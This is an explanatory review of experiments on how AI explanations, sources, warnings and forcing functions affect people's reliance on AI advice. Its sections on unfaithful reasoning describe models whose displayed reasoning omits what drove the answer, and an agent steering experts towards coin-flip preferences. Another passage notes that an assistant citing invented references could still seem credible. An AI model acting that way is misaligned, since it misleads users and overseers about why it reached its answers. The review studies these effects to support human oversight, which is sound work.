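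This probably removed the hesitation that might have helped them. Chen and colleagues had thought that a model's reasoning, with its self-checks and inconsistencies, could help users judge when the model was wrong. In their sample prompt, two of the ten past candidates had the same ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the employer hired one and rejected the other, which strongly suggests that something besides education and experience mattered. The sample reasoning that participants would have read for a new candidate doesn't mention this inconsistency. It lists past cases that support rejecting the candidate and ends with a rejection.

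If people had read about the conflict in the trace, they might have remembered why personality fit mattered. But Chen and colleagues condensed the text to imitate the abbreviated reasoning that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini display, so their version may be closer than a full trace to what most people read.

### Screening real proposals

The hiring game has a right answer because the researchers wrote the formula, but most organisations that choose between candidates or projects have no such formula. *The Narrative AI Advantage* describes a field experiment that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first reported in 2024. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs annual funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community volunteers, assessed 48 real submissions to a competition on global health equity and decided whether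 each was good enough to advance.

The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions in total.

The recommendation itself had a large effect. Okoone, a technology firm, summarizes the newest version of the paper in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. According to this summary, people without AI matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time, while people who saw the recommendations matched them about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Seeing the recommendation therefore eliminated almost half of the disagreements. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to align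 with it. This is consistent with Okoone's figures only if it means about 19 percentage points, since 75% is nearly 40% more than 54%.

The reported effect of the rationale has changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues found that rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or when it recommended failing one on objective criteria (measurable facts). When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria (matters of opinion), evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers. The researchers concluded that AI could standardise objective judgments but that subjective ones still needed human oversight.

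The 2025 version also reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it. Adding rationales to the recommendations made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues add that rationales may have led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

The newest version reports less favorable results for rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes it as finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality but recommendations with rationales did not. Okoone reports that with rationales, evaluators let through fewer weak proposals but rejected "substantially" more good ones. Rejecting a good proposal is usually the worse error in the first round of a competition, because reviewers can still reject a weak proposal later but will not see the good one again.

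The evaluators and proposals were the same in every version, so the conclusion presumably changed because of a new analysis, not new evidence. Earlier, both kinds of AI support were said to help; now only recommendations without a rationale are. This is a reason to be cautious about the latest conclusion. However, versions from both 2025 and 2026 report that adding a rationale gave no improvement over the recommendation alone.

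Okoone's equal agreement rates also seem to conflict with Wright's report that rationales made evaluators defer more. Both could be correct if rationales mainly made advice to reject more persuasive, because a rise in agreement on some rejections could be hidden in an average over all recommendations, particularly if agreement on passes fell slightly.

"Decision quality" here means agreement with a panel of four experts. The 2024 version acknowledges that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. A proposal that evaluators wrongly rejected is therefore one the panel would have advanced, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. The panel is a reasonable standard for an organisation that wants its first-round screeners to choose as its experts would, but a weaker basis for claims about which unconventional ideas had potential.

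Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse activity to see how closely evaluators engaged with the advice. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who engaged more were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. This suggests some of them used the rationale to find mistakes. But a revised summary of their 2024 paper reports that for subjective criteria, more engagement went with more agreement, particularly when there was no rationale. Evaluators may also have clicked more because they already doubted the advice, so the mouse data can't establish that engagement caused the overrides.

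### Whether persuasive wording matters

Rationales may increase agreement because language models write persuasively, in which case plainer writing should reduce it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people's incomes were above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

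Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. As for reliance, only neutral explanations clearly increased it compared with predictions alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The presence of reasons seems to have mattered more than how forcefully they were worded, just as it seems to have mattered more than their length in the résumé experiment.

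In an exploratory analysis, people in every group followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. That ability was clearest among people who saw no explanation. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and sometimes more.

The results show no substantial improvement in accuracy, but they can't rule out a slight one from people simply copying a fairly good model more often. If an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations raise agreement by 5 points for right and wrong advice alike, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if agreement with wrong advice rose more than twice as much as agreement with right advice. Eighty people per type of explanation, making 20 decisions each, are too few to detect a 2-point gain reliably.

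Comparisons of people's accuracy with the AI's are similarly inconclusive. About 31% of people who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Extremely persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide once the explanation had finished appearing, without making them more accurate.

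Ruth Cohen and colleagues have also weakened an earlier claim. In their experiments, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people recovered from 16.2% of an AI's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimate of the chance that it was right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and reported that error recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support they tested (p = 0.055). The gap may be real, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

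### Why reasons may persuade more than they inform

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with one. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Someone who reads a convincing explanation should still put the chance that the answer is right at 70%. If only 45% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the estimate should rise to 82%.

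Greater confidence after hearing a human adviser's explanation is often justified, because people tend to struggle to defend a bad answer on a subject they know well. A language model can write fluently in defense of a good or bad answer, so anyone who judges its explanations as they would a colleague's will become more confident without good reason.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For four analytical choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

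Both options were defensible, so accepting either was not an error and doesn't count as over-reliance. The study also didn't test an agent that stated a preference without arguing for it, so the arguments may account for only part of the effect. But honest arguments did not help the specialists reach a view independent of the coin. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

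People may also count the same evidence twice. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research that found decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. The résumé experiment illustrates how this could happen.

Suppose a candidate's education and experience favour hiring her by 3 to 1, and her poor personality fit favours rejecting her by 4 to 1. Together these give odds of 3 to 4, so a manager should reject her. An AI recommends hiring her based on the same education and experience. If the manager treats this recommendation as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 3 again, they become 9 to 4 in favour, and the company hires the wrong person. The manager considered personality fit but counted her education and experience twice.

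In principle, reasons should make double counting easier to avoid, because they show that the AI relied on facts the manager had already considered. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people either don't notice this overlap or don't adjust enough for it. Their experiment did not test for double counting directly, so the higher agreement could also come from greater trust in the AI's ability.

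A third possibility is that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. Wright quotes the MIT Solve researchers as concluding this. They found fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects flawed advice. Consistent with this, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that participants who made more use of an AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. The link with explanations was modest (a correlation of 0.26), and causation may run the other way, since people who already trust an AI have less reason to look at the evidence.

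An AI's reasons can still reveal an error that a bare answer would hide, such as when they include a false claim about the case, cite a source that doesn't support a statement, or contradict each other. The experiments above gave people few such clues. The AI's reasons were mostly accurate descriptions of facts that participants could already see, and when a recommendation was wrong, the problem was usually something the text didn't mention.

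Experts may be better at noticing omissions, though the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts such as doctors might resist an AI because they are confident in their own knowledge, or trust it more if it used the language of their field. In the MIT Solve experiment, subject expertise gave no visible protection.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

Displayed reasoning may also not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does. One way to test this is to change something that might influence the model and keep everything else the same. If the answer changes but the reasoning never mentions the cause, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if every sentence in it is true.

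Rationales that a model writes after its answer are the clearest case of explanations that played no part in producing the answer. Marusich and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to state its prediction first and then explain it. Language models produce text in order, so the explanation could not have contributed to the prediction. The researchers also obtained neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations for the same predictions, and at most one of the three could accurately describe how the model reached a given prediction.

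The requested style may have affected some predictions. In 5 of 116 cases, GPT-4o's predictions differed across the three prompts, although the facts of the case were identical. Some of these differences could be random variation in the model's output. If the style did cause any of them, an explanation that cited only the student's study time or the worker's education would have left out the deciding factor.

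Sarkar (2024) argues that such text should not count as explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process behind the output. Lane and colleagues similarly describe the rationales in their experiment as plausible narratives, not insight into how GPT-4 works. Both are right about how the text is produced, but a rationale can still be useful. A lawyer may decide by instinct that a contract is risky and then look for the clause that makes it so. If the clause is there, the client should worry about it, whatever first prompted the lawyer's concern.

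A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to work the answer out. But the trace can still omit things that influenced the answer, and users often see only an edited version. In the résumé experiment, the text was rewritten under instructions to support a decision Gemini had already reached, so the rewritten text would have been a poor record of Gemini's reasoning even if the original trace had been faithful.

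A recent experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues gives evidence of how little users may notice about why an agent prefers an option. The researchers set the agent's preferences by coin flip, which the specialists did not know. The agent's arguments were honest, and many specialists adopted them, but they concerned only the merits of each option and did not reveal why the agent favoured one over the other. The researchers deliberately separated the arguments from the cause of the preference, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that experts can work through an analysis with an agent and mostly follow its preference without knowing where that preference came from.

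How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user is trying to judge. A manager deciding on one candidate mainly needs to know whether the stated reasons are true and whether they leave anything out. If the AI cites a better-educated applicant whom the company rejected, the manager can look up that applicant, and the comparison is equally relevant whether or not it influenced the model. But a manager deciding which future recommendations to distrust needs to know what drives them. Unfaithful reasoning is most harmful in this second case because it can be clear and sensible while misdescribing how the system works.

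## Reasons that can be checked

Most of the reasons in the experiments above, including the résumé experiment, gave people nothing to look up. A source, a quotation or a calculation gives a reader a way to discover that an answer is wrong. But she has to make the effort to check, and most of the time she will find that the answer was right.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from getting it right, though not necessarily consciously. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. Explanations should therefore reduce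 over-reliance when they make checking much easier.

A simplified rule illustrates the idea, although Vasconcelos and colleagues don't use this formula. A person should check an answer if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability she gives to the AI being right, *q* is the chance that checking would catch an error, *L* is what she would lose from an error, and *c* is the cost of the effort of checking. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, expects a check to catch half of its errors, and would lose $10 from an error. Checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 = $1, so she should check if the effort costs her less than $1.

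A fluent rationale that raises *p* to 0.95 cuts the value of checking to $0.25. A rationale that leaves *p* unchanged but shows the figures behind the answer, raising *q* to 0.9, increases the value to $1.80. Many rationales probably do both, which makes checking worth $0.45, less than with no rationale. A convincing rationale can therefore discourage checking even when it is easy to check, and it will lead to more checking only if it also reduces the effort enough.

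People are sometimes right to check less. If the AI really is right 95% of the time, $0.25 is the correct value. A rationale does harm when it makes people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were about as accurate. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

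On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. It made no difference on the smallest mazes, as the account predicts, because people could solve them about as easily as they could trace a path. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

Other participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". Their over-reliance was no lower than that of participants who got no explanation, even on the largest mazes. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze. This is discouraging for chat assistants, whose explanations are mostly text.

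People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but if software could mark its own errors this clearly, there would be little need for a person to catch them.

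One weakness of the account is that someone could use it to explain almost any failure after the fact, by assuming that the explanation was too much work to check. The fifth study partly addresses this by measuring how much of their pay for a maze participants would give up for an explanation. On medium mazes, they would give up about 2 cents more for a highlighted path than for written directions, and the highlighted path was also the one that had reduced over-reliance.

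Shaw and Nave's puzzles are harder for the account to explain, because people who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers even though checking an answer takes seconds. This could fit the account if participants trusted the chatbot a great deal or cared little about the result, but some may never have considered checking. The film questions fit better, because payment gave people a reason to check, but they had little to check the answers against.

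*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five where they did, people working with AI did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed the same advantage, and in those three it also appeared when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

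A check can also be better at confirming an answer than at refuting it. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but if the path goes through a wall, another route may still exist. Similarly, a source that doesn't support an answer is a bad reason to believe it, but the answer may still be right.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues directly compared explanations with sources. They gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer was randomly assigned to come with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table's last column averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

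| Shown with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a check should. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

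The advantage of sources depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, they would score higher with explanations alone than with sources alone once the assistant was right more than about 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they would score about 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. A company that measures only average accuracy could therefore have good reason to prefer persuasive explanations, even though its users would catch fewer errors.

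Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source, and people clicked on at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People also spent about a minute longer on questions where they clicked. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may account for only part of the 13-point difference. Even people who clicked usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong, so *q* in the rule was low even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

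People also treated sources as a sign of credibility. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made Theta more believable. An assistant that invented its references could seem just as credible to anyone who didn't click the links.

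Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

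In Kim and colleagues' study, the contradictions arose naturally in three answers and were not assigned at random, so those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Readers needed no outside information to spot the contradictions, but about seven in ten still gave Theta's answer.

### Showing the evidence or describing it

When people cannot check whether an answer is correct, explanations seem to do little except persuade. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated this situation and found that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect.

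But people may also fail to check the evidence themselves when an AI can read it for them. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

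| Material for checking | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. Judging from the averages, people with the AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those with the full article and 19% for those with the three paragraphs. People with the AI explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers, while those with the paragraphs rejected about one in six. Someone assembling a medical dataset would probably prefer the paragraphs, because she can recheck a right answer she has rejected but may never revisit a wrong one she has accepted.

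People who saw AI explanations also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, which fits the idea that explanations raise *p*. But Irons and colleagues had given them a particular reason for trust by telling them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had prompted this second AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. A model asked to look for errors might have helped people more.

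*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI explanations when people could also check the evidence themselves. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong on half the claims. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation cited specific passages in two evidence documents, which all participants could open on the same screen.

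Explanations made no consistent difference to how often people relied on the AI. They relied on its wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. They relied on its right verdicts 71% to 76% of the time. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked on links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped by making them quicker to open.

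People read less when they were given an explanation. In the two groups that received one, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. The groups with explanations were not measurably worse at rejecting bad verdicts, perhaps because the explanations helped them see where to look. This is a better result than most earlier experiments on rationales found.

The study by Warren and colleagues doesn't prove that the evidence prevented over-reliance, because it had no group without evidence. Participants could also choose "more research" over the AI's verdict without penalty, and they did so for about 27% of the correct verdicts. The task encouraged them to consider the AI's output. In early trials, people who were asked only whether a claim was true had concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI's output, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute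 limit for each claim.

### Bad reasons and confident wording

People notice some bad reasons, but noticing one doesn't necessarily improve the decision. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, half with a correct rationale and half with a flawed one. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with correct rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones.

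In the researchers' example, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake was under-relying on the AI. If the other questions worked the same way, the 8-point drop reflects correct answers that people rejected rather than wrong answers they caught. Their suspicion was still reasonable, since a model that misplaces Miami may be wrong about other things, but a reader who knew some geography could accept the answer despite the faulty reasoning.

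Sun and colleagues also ended some rationales with a sentence about the model's confidence. People accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed uncertainty. The researchers attached these sentences equally to correct and flawed rationales, so they gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound. Yet the 12-point gap between certain and unsure was at least as large as the effect of a flaw in the reasoning. The study was small and its questions were fairly easy, but it shows how wording can change *p* without giving people anything more to check.

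### Warnings without new evidence

An assistant can also try to make people more careful by warning them. In an experiment first posted in December 2024, Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 people, using the modified advice described earlier. The table gives the results for LSAT questions where people initially disagreed with the AI. The last column is the ratio of the two rates.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
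|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Argument without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder reliably improved the ratio. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, although this could be due to chance. If the effect is real, these two changes could do more harm than good when the AI is accurate. For example, if the AI were right in nine out of ten disagreements, these figures imply that people would make the better choice about 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting.

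The highlighting did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. It marked words the model had assigned a low probability, and a model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use while being right about the fact. The reminder added no evidence either, but it took almost no time to read, and people could respond by working through the logic of the question again.

On the second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, none of the changes reliably improved appropriate reliance. In one version, people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves. They moved their estimates towards helpful advice by any amount only 67% of the time, compared with 91% when the AI stated its estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people found the calculation not worth the effort, which fits the cost-benefit account. Cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make users think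 before going on, also risk putting people off good advice.

People's own confidence was also an unreliable sign of whether they had chosen well. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had chosen well. The reminder did better here too, as people who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and their participants typically finished the experiment in under ten minutes.

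## Asking users to find the assumptions in an AI plan

A cognitive forcing function is harder for a user to ignore than a reminder to verify an AI's answer, because the software won't continue until she has taken a step that should make her think. The idea comes from medicine. Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they need but put it together badly, so medical researchers tried checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative.

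In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, *c* is the effort that checking takes. A forcing function makes the user put in part of that effort, so finishing the check takes less effort than doing all of it. But she may click through the step without thinking.

### Making people wait for the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI-assisted decisions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

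Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| Support | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
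|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance by 16 points. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people without AI still did far better than people with a forcing function.

Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so the gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong probably came with a loss when it was right. The averages imply that with correct suggestions, people found the correct ingredient about 72% of the time when suggestions were immediate and 67% with forcing functions. Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern with highlighted words.

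The three forcing functions did not differ measurably from each other, although one requires people to choose an answer first and another only makes them wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form their own view while they wait. If so, the delay helps only because people happen to use it to think, and they may stop doing so once they get used to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether forcing functions widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the first group benefited most, which is true of the stricter measure, getting both ingredients right. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised this from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. But the two groups gained almost equally on picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

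A more practical problem is that people don't like forcing functions. Participants rated them as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings would probably remove the feature that helps users catch errors.

All three designs also give the user only the AI's suggestion to consider. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing explains the machine's decision but offers little help with other options.

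Another kind of forcing function withholds part of the explanation instead of the answer, so the user has to work out the rest of the AI's rationale herself. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested these partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that partial explanations can reduce over-reliance. This is a little surprising on the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because a partial explanation takes more work to check than a complete one. Partial explanations could still help if a complete explanation makes the answer look more finished than a partial one does.

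### Reviewing a plan

AI assistants increasingly write out a plan before they carry out a long task. The plan lets users catch misunderstandings of the task, but they can accept a plausible plan as uncritically as a plausible answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would make people review it more carefully.

They mistakenly describe the earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. Its three forcing functions only delayed or withheld the suggestion and left the user to decide what to think about. Asking about the plan's assumptions is therefore a more direct intervention than anything in the 2021 experiment.

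In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States each reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced them in advance, so everyone judged the same text. In the second task, participants saw the following screens.

1. The participant reads that she is preparing a report on user reviews of a productivity app. The reviews praise the app's design but also complain that syncing fails and reminders disappear.
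2. She clicks a button for AI help. A six-step plan appears, followed by a draft of about 520 words. Step 5 is the seeded error: "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements." The draft accordingly describes a largely positive experience and dismisses the complaints as minor.
3. She rates how well she understands the plan and how close the plan and draft are to being ready, from 1 to 5.
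4. She answers the question for her group, or clicks "Proceed" if her group has none.
5. She rates readiness again and writes feedback for the AI. The researchers have told her that good feedback could earn a bonus.
6. She rates how demanding the task was and, if she had a question, how demanding and helpful it was.

People in the assumptions group had to open at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed when writing it. They could tick one or both of two suggested assumptions, or write their own. People in the what-if group chose the most critical step in the plan and wrote a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, in that order. None of the questions had a right answer.

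The other two seeded errors were of different kinds. A plan for summarising a city council meeting for the mayor left out the follow-up actions the instructions had asked for. A plan for summarising an article about new research on when Anne Frank died added irrelevant steps about her resilience and her diary's symbolism, although the readers were museum executives who wanted only the new findings. The remaining two tasks, a short library notice and an essay on importing prescription drugs, had no seeded error.

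Ghosh and colleagues judged reliance from participants' written feedback. Accepting work with a seeded error counted as over-reliance, and rejecting work without one counted as under-reliance. Reviewing drafts is closer to real office work than choosing between two answers, but it is harder to score because the drafts had faults that the researchers hadn't planted. The council summary calls the vote unanimous, though the minutes don't record that. A participant who corrected this but didn't notice that the follow-up actions were missing would have scored as inaccurate. The supposedly error-free essay, meant for a meeting with the health ministry, cites its source text file by name. A participant who rejected it for that reason was reading carefully but might have counted as under-relying.

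### Results of the two questions

The assumptions group had the best results on most measures, but few of its advantages were statistically reliable. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Assumptions group's rank among the four groups | Compared with the what-if group | Compared with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Lowest | Lower (p = 0.008) | No reliable difference |
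| Under-reliance | Lowest | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Accuracy of feedback | Highest | Higher (p = 0.04) | No reliable difference |
| Changed readiness rating | Highest | Higher (p = 0.03) | Higher (p = 0.03) |

Over-reliance differed substantially between the two questions. The effect size (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1) corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if the average rate of over-reliance was between 20% and 80%.

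Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but neither question group differed reliably from the group with no question. The what-if group had the highest over-reliance, above even the no-question group, so the large gap between the two question groups could be partly because the what-if question made people less critical. Someone who has just explained why a step is essential may be more inclined to approve the plan that contains it.

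The group that answered both questions did not differ reliably from any other group in over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two questions spread people's attention too thinly.

The assumptions question also added no measurable mental load, as overall workload was similar in all four groups (p = 0.39). When people rated the question itself, they found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together (p = 0.01), but not measurably less demanding than the what-if question alone. The format may partly explain this, since ticking a box is easier than writing an answer.

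People in the assumptions group were more likely to change their readiness rating after the question, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning. Any change counted, including raising the rating of a flawed draft. People also changed their ratings only slightly more often on tasks with seeded errors than on tasks without them, and that difference could be due to chance. Once the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks, the groups no longer differed reliably.

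In that analysis, personality predicted changes of mind better than the questions did. Each extra point on a six-point scale of open-minded thinking was associated with 40% lower odds of changing a rating. A possible explanation for this surprising result is that more open-minded people considered the draft more carefully before first rating it.

### An analysis that seems to point the other way

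The simple comparison of over-reliance between the two questions treats 285 judgments as independent, although they came from 95 people who each reviewed three flawed drafts. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to accuracy on all five tasks, allowing for repeated judgments by the same person.

The model's estimates, as published, contradict the main result. Estimated accuracy is 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as consistent with their other findings.

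The most likely explanation is that the outcome was coded backwards, which would make 33% the rate of mistakes, not of accurate feedback. The model's accuracy estimates put the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw data. They are also higher for the tasks with seeded errors, where raw accuracy was lower.

If this explanation is right, the model would strengthen the case for the assumptions question by showing that it more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). However, another comparison of the same two groups in the same model gives p = 0.33, and both p-values can hardly be correct. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve this, the main evidence is still the comparison between the two questions.

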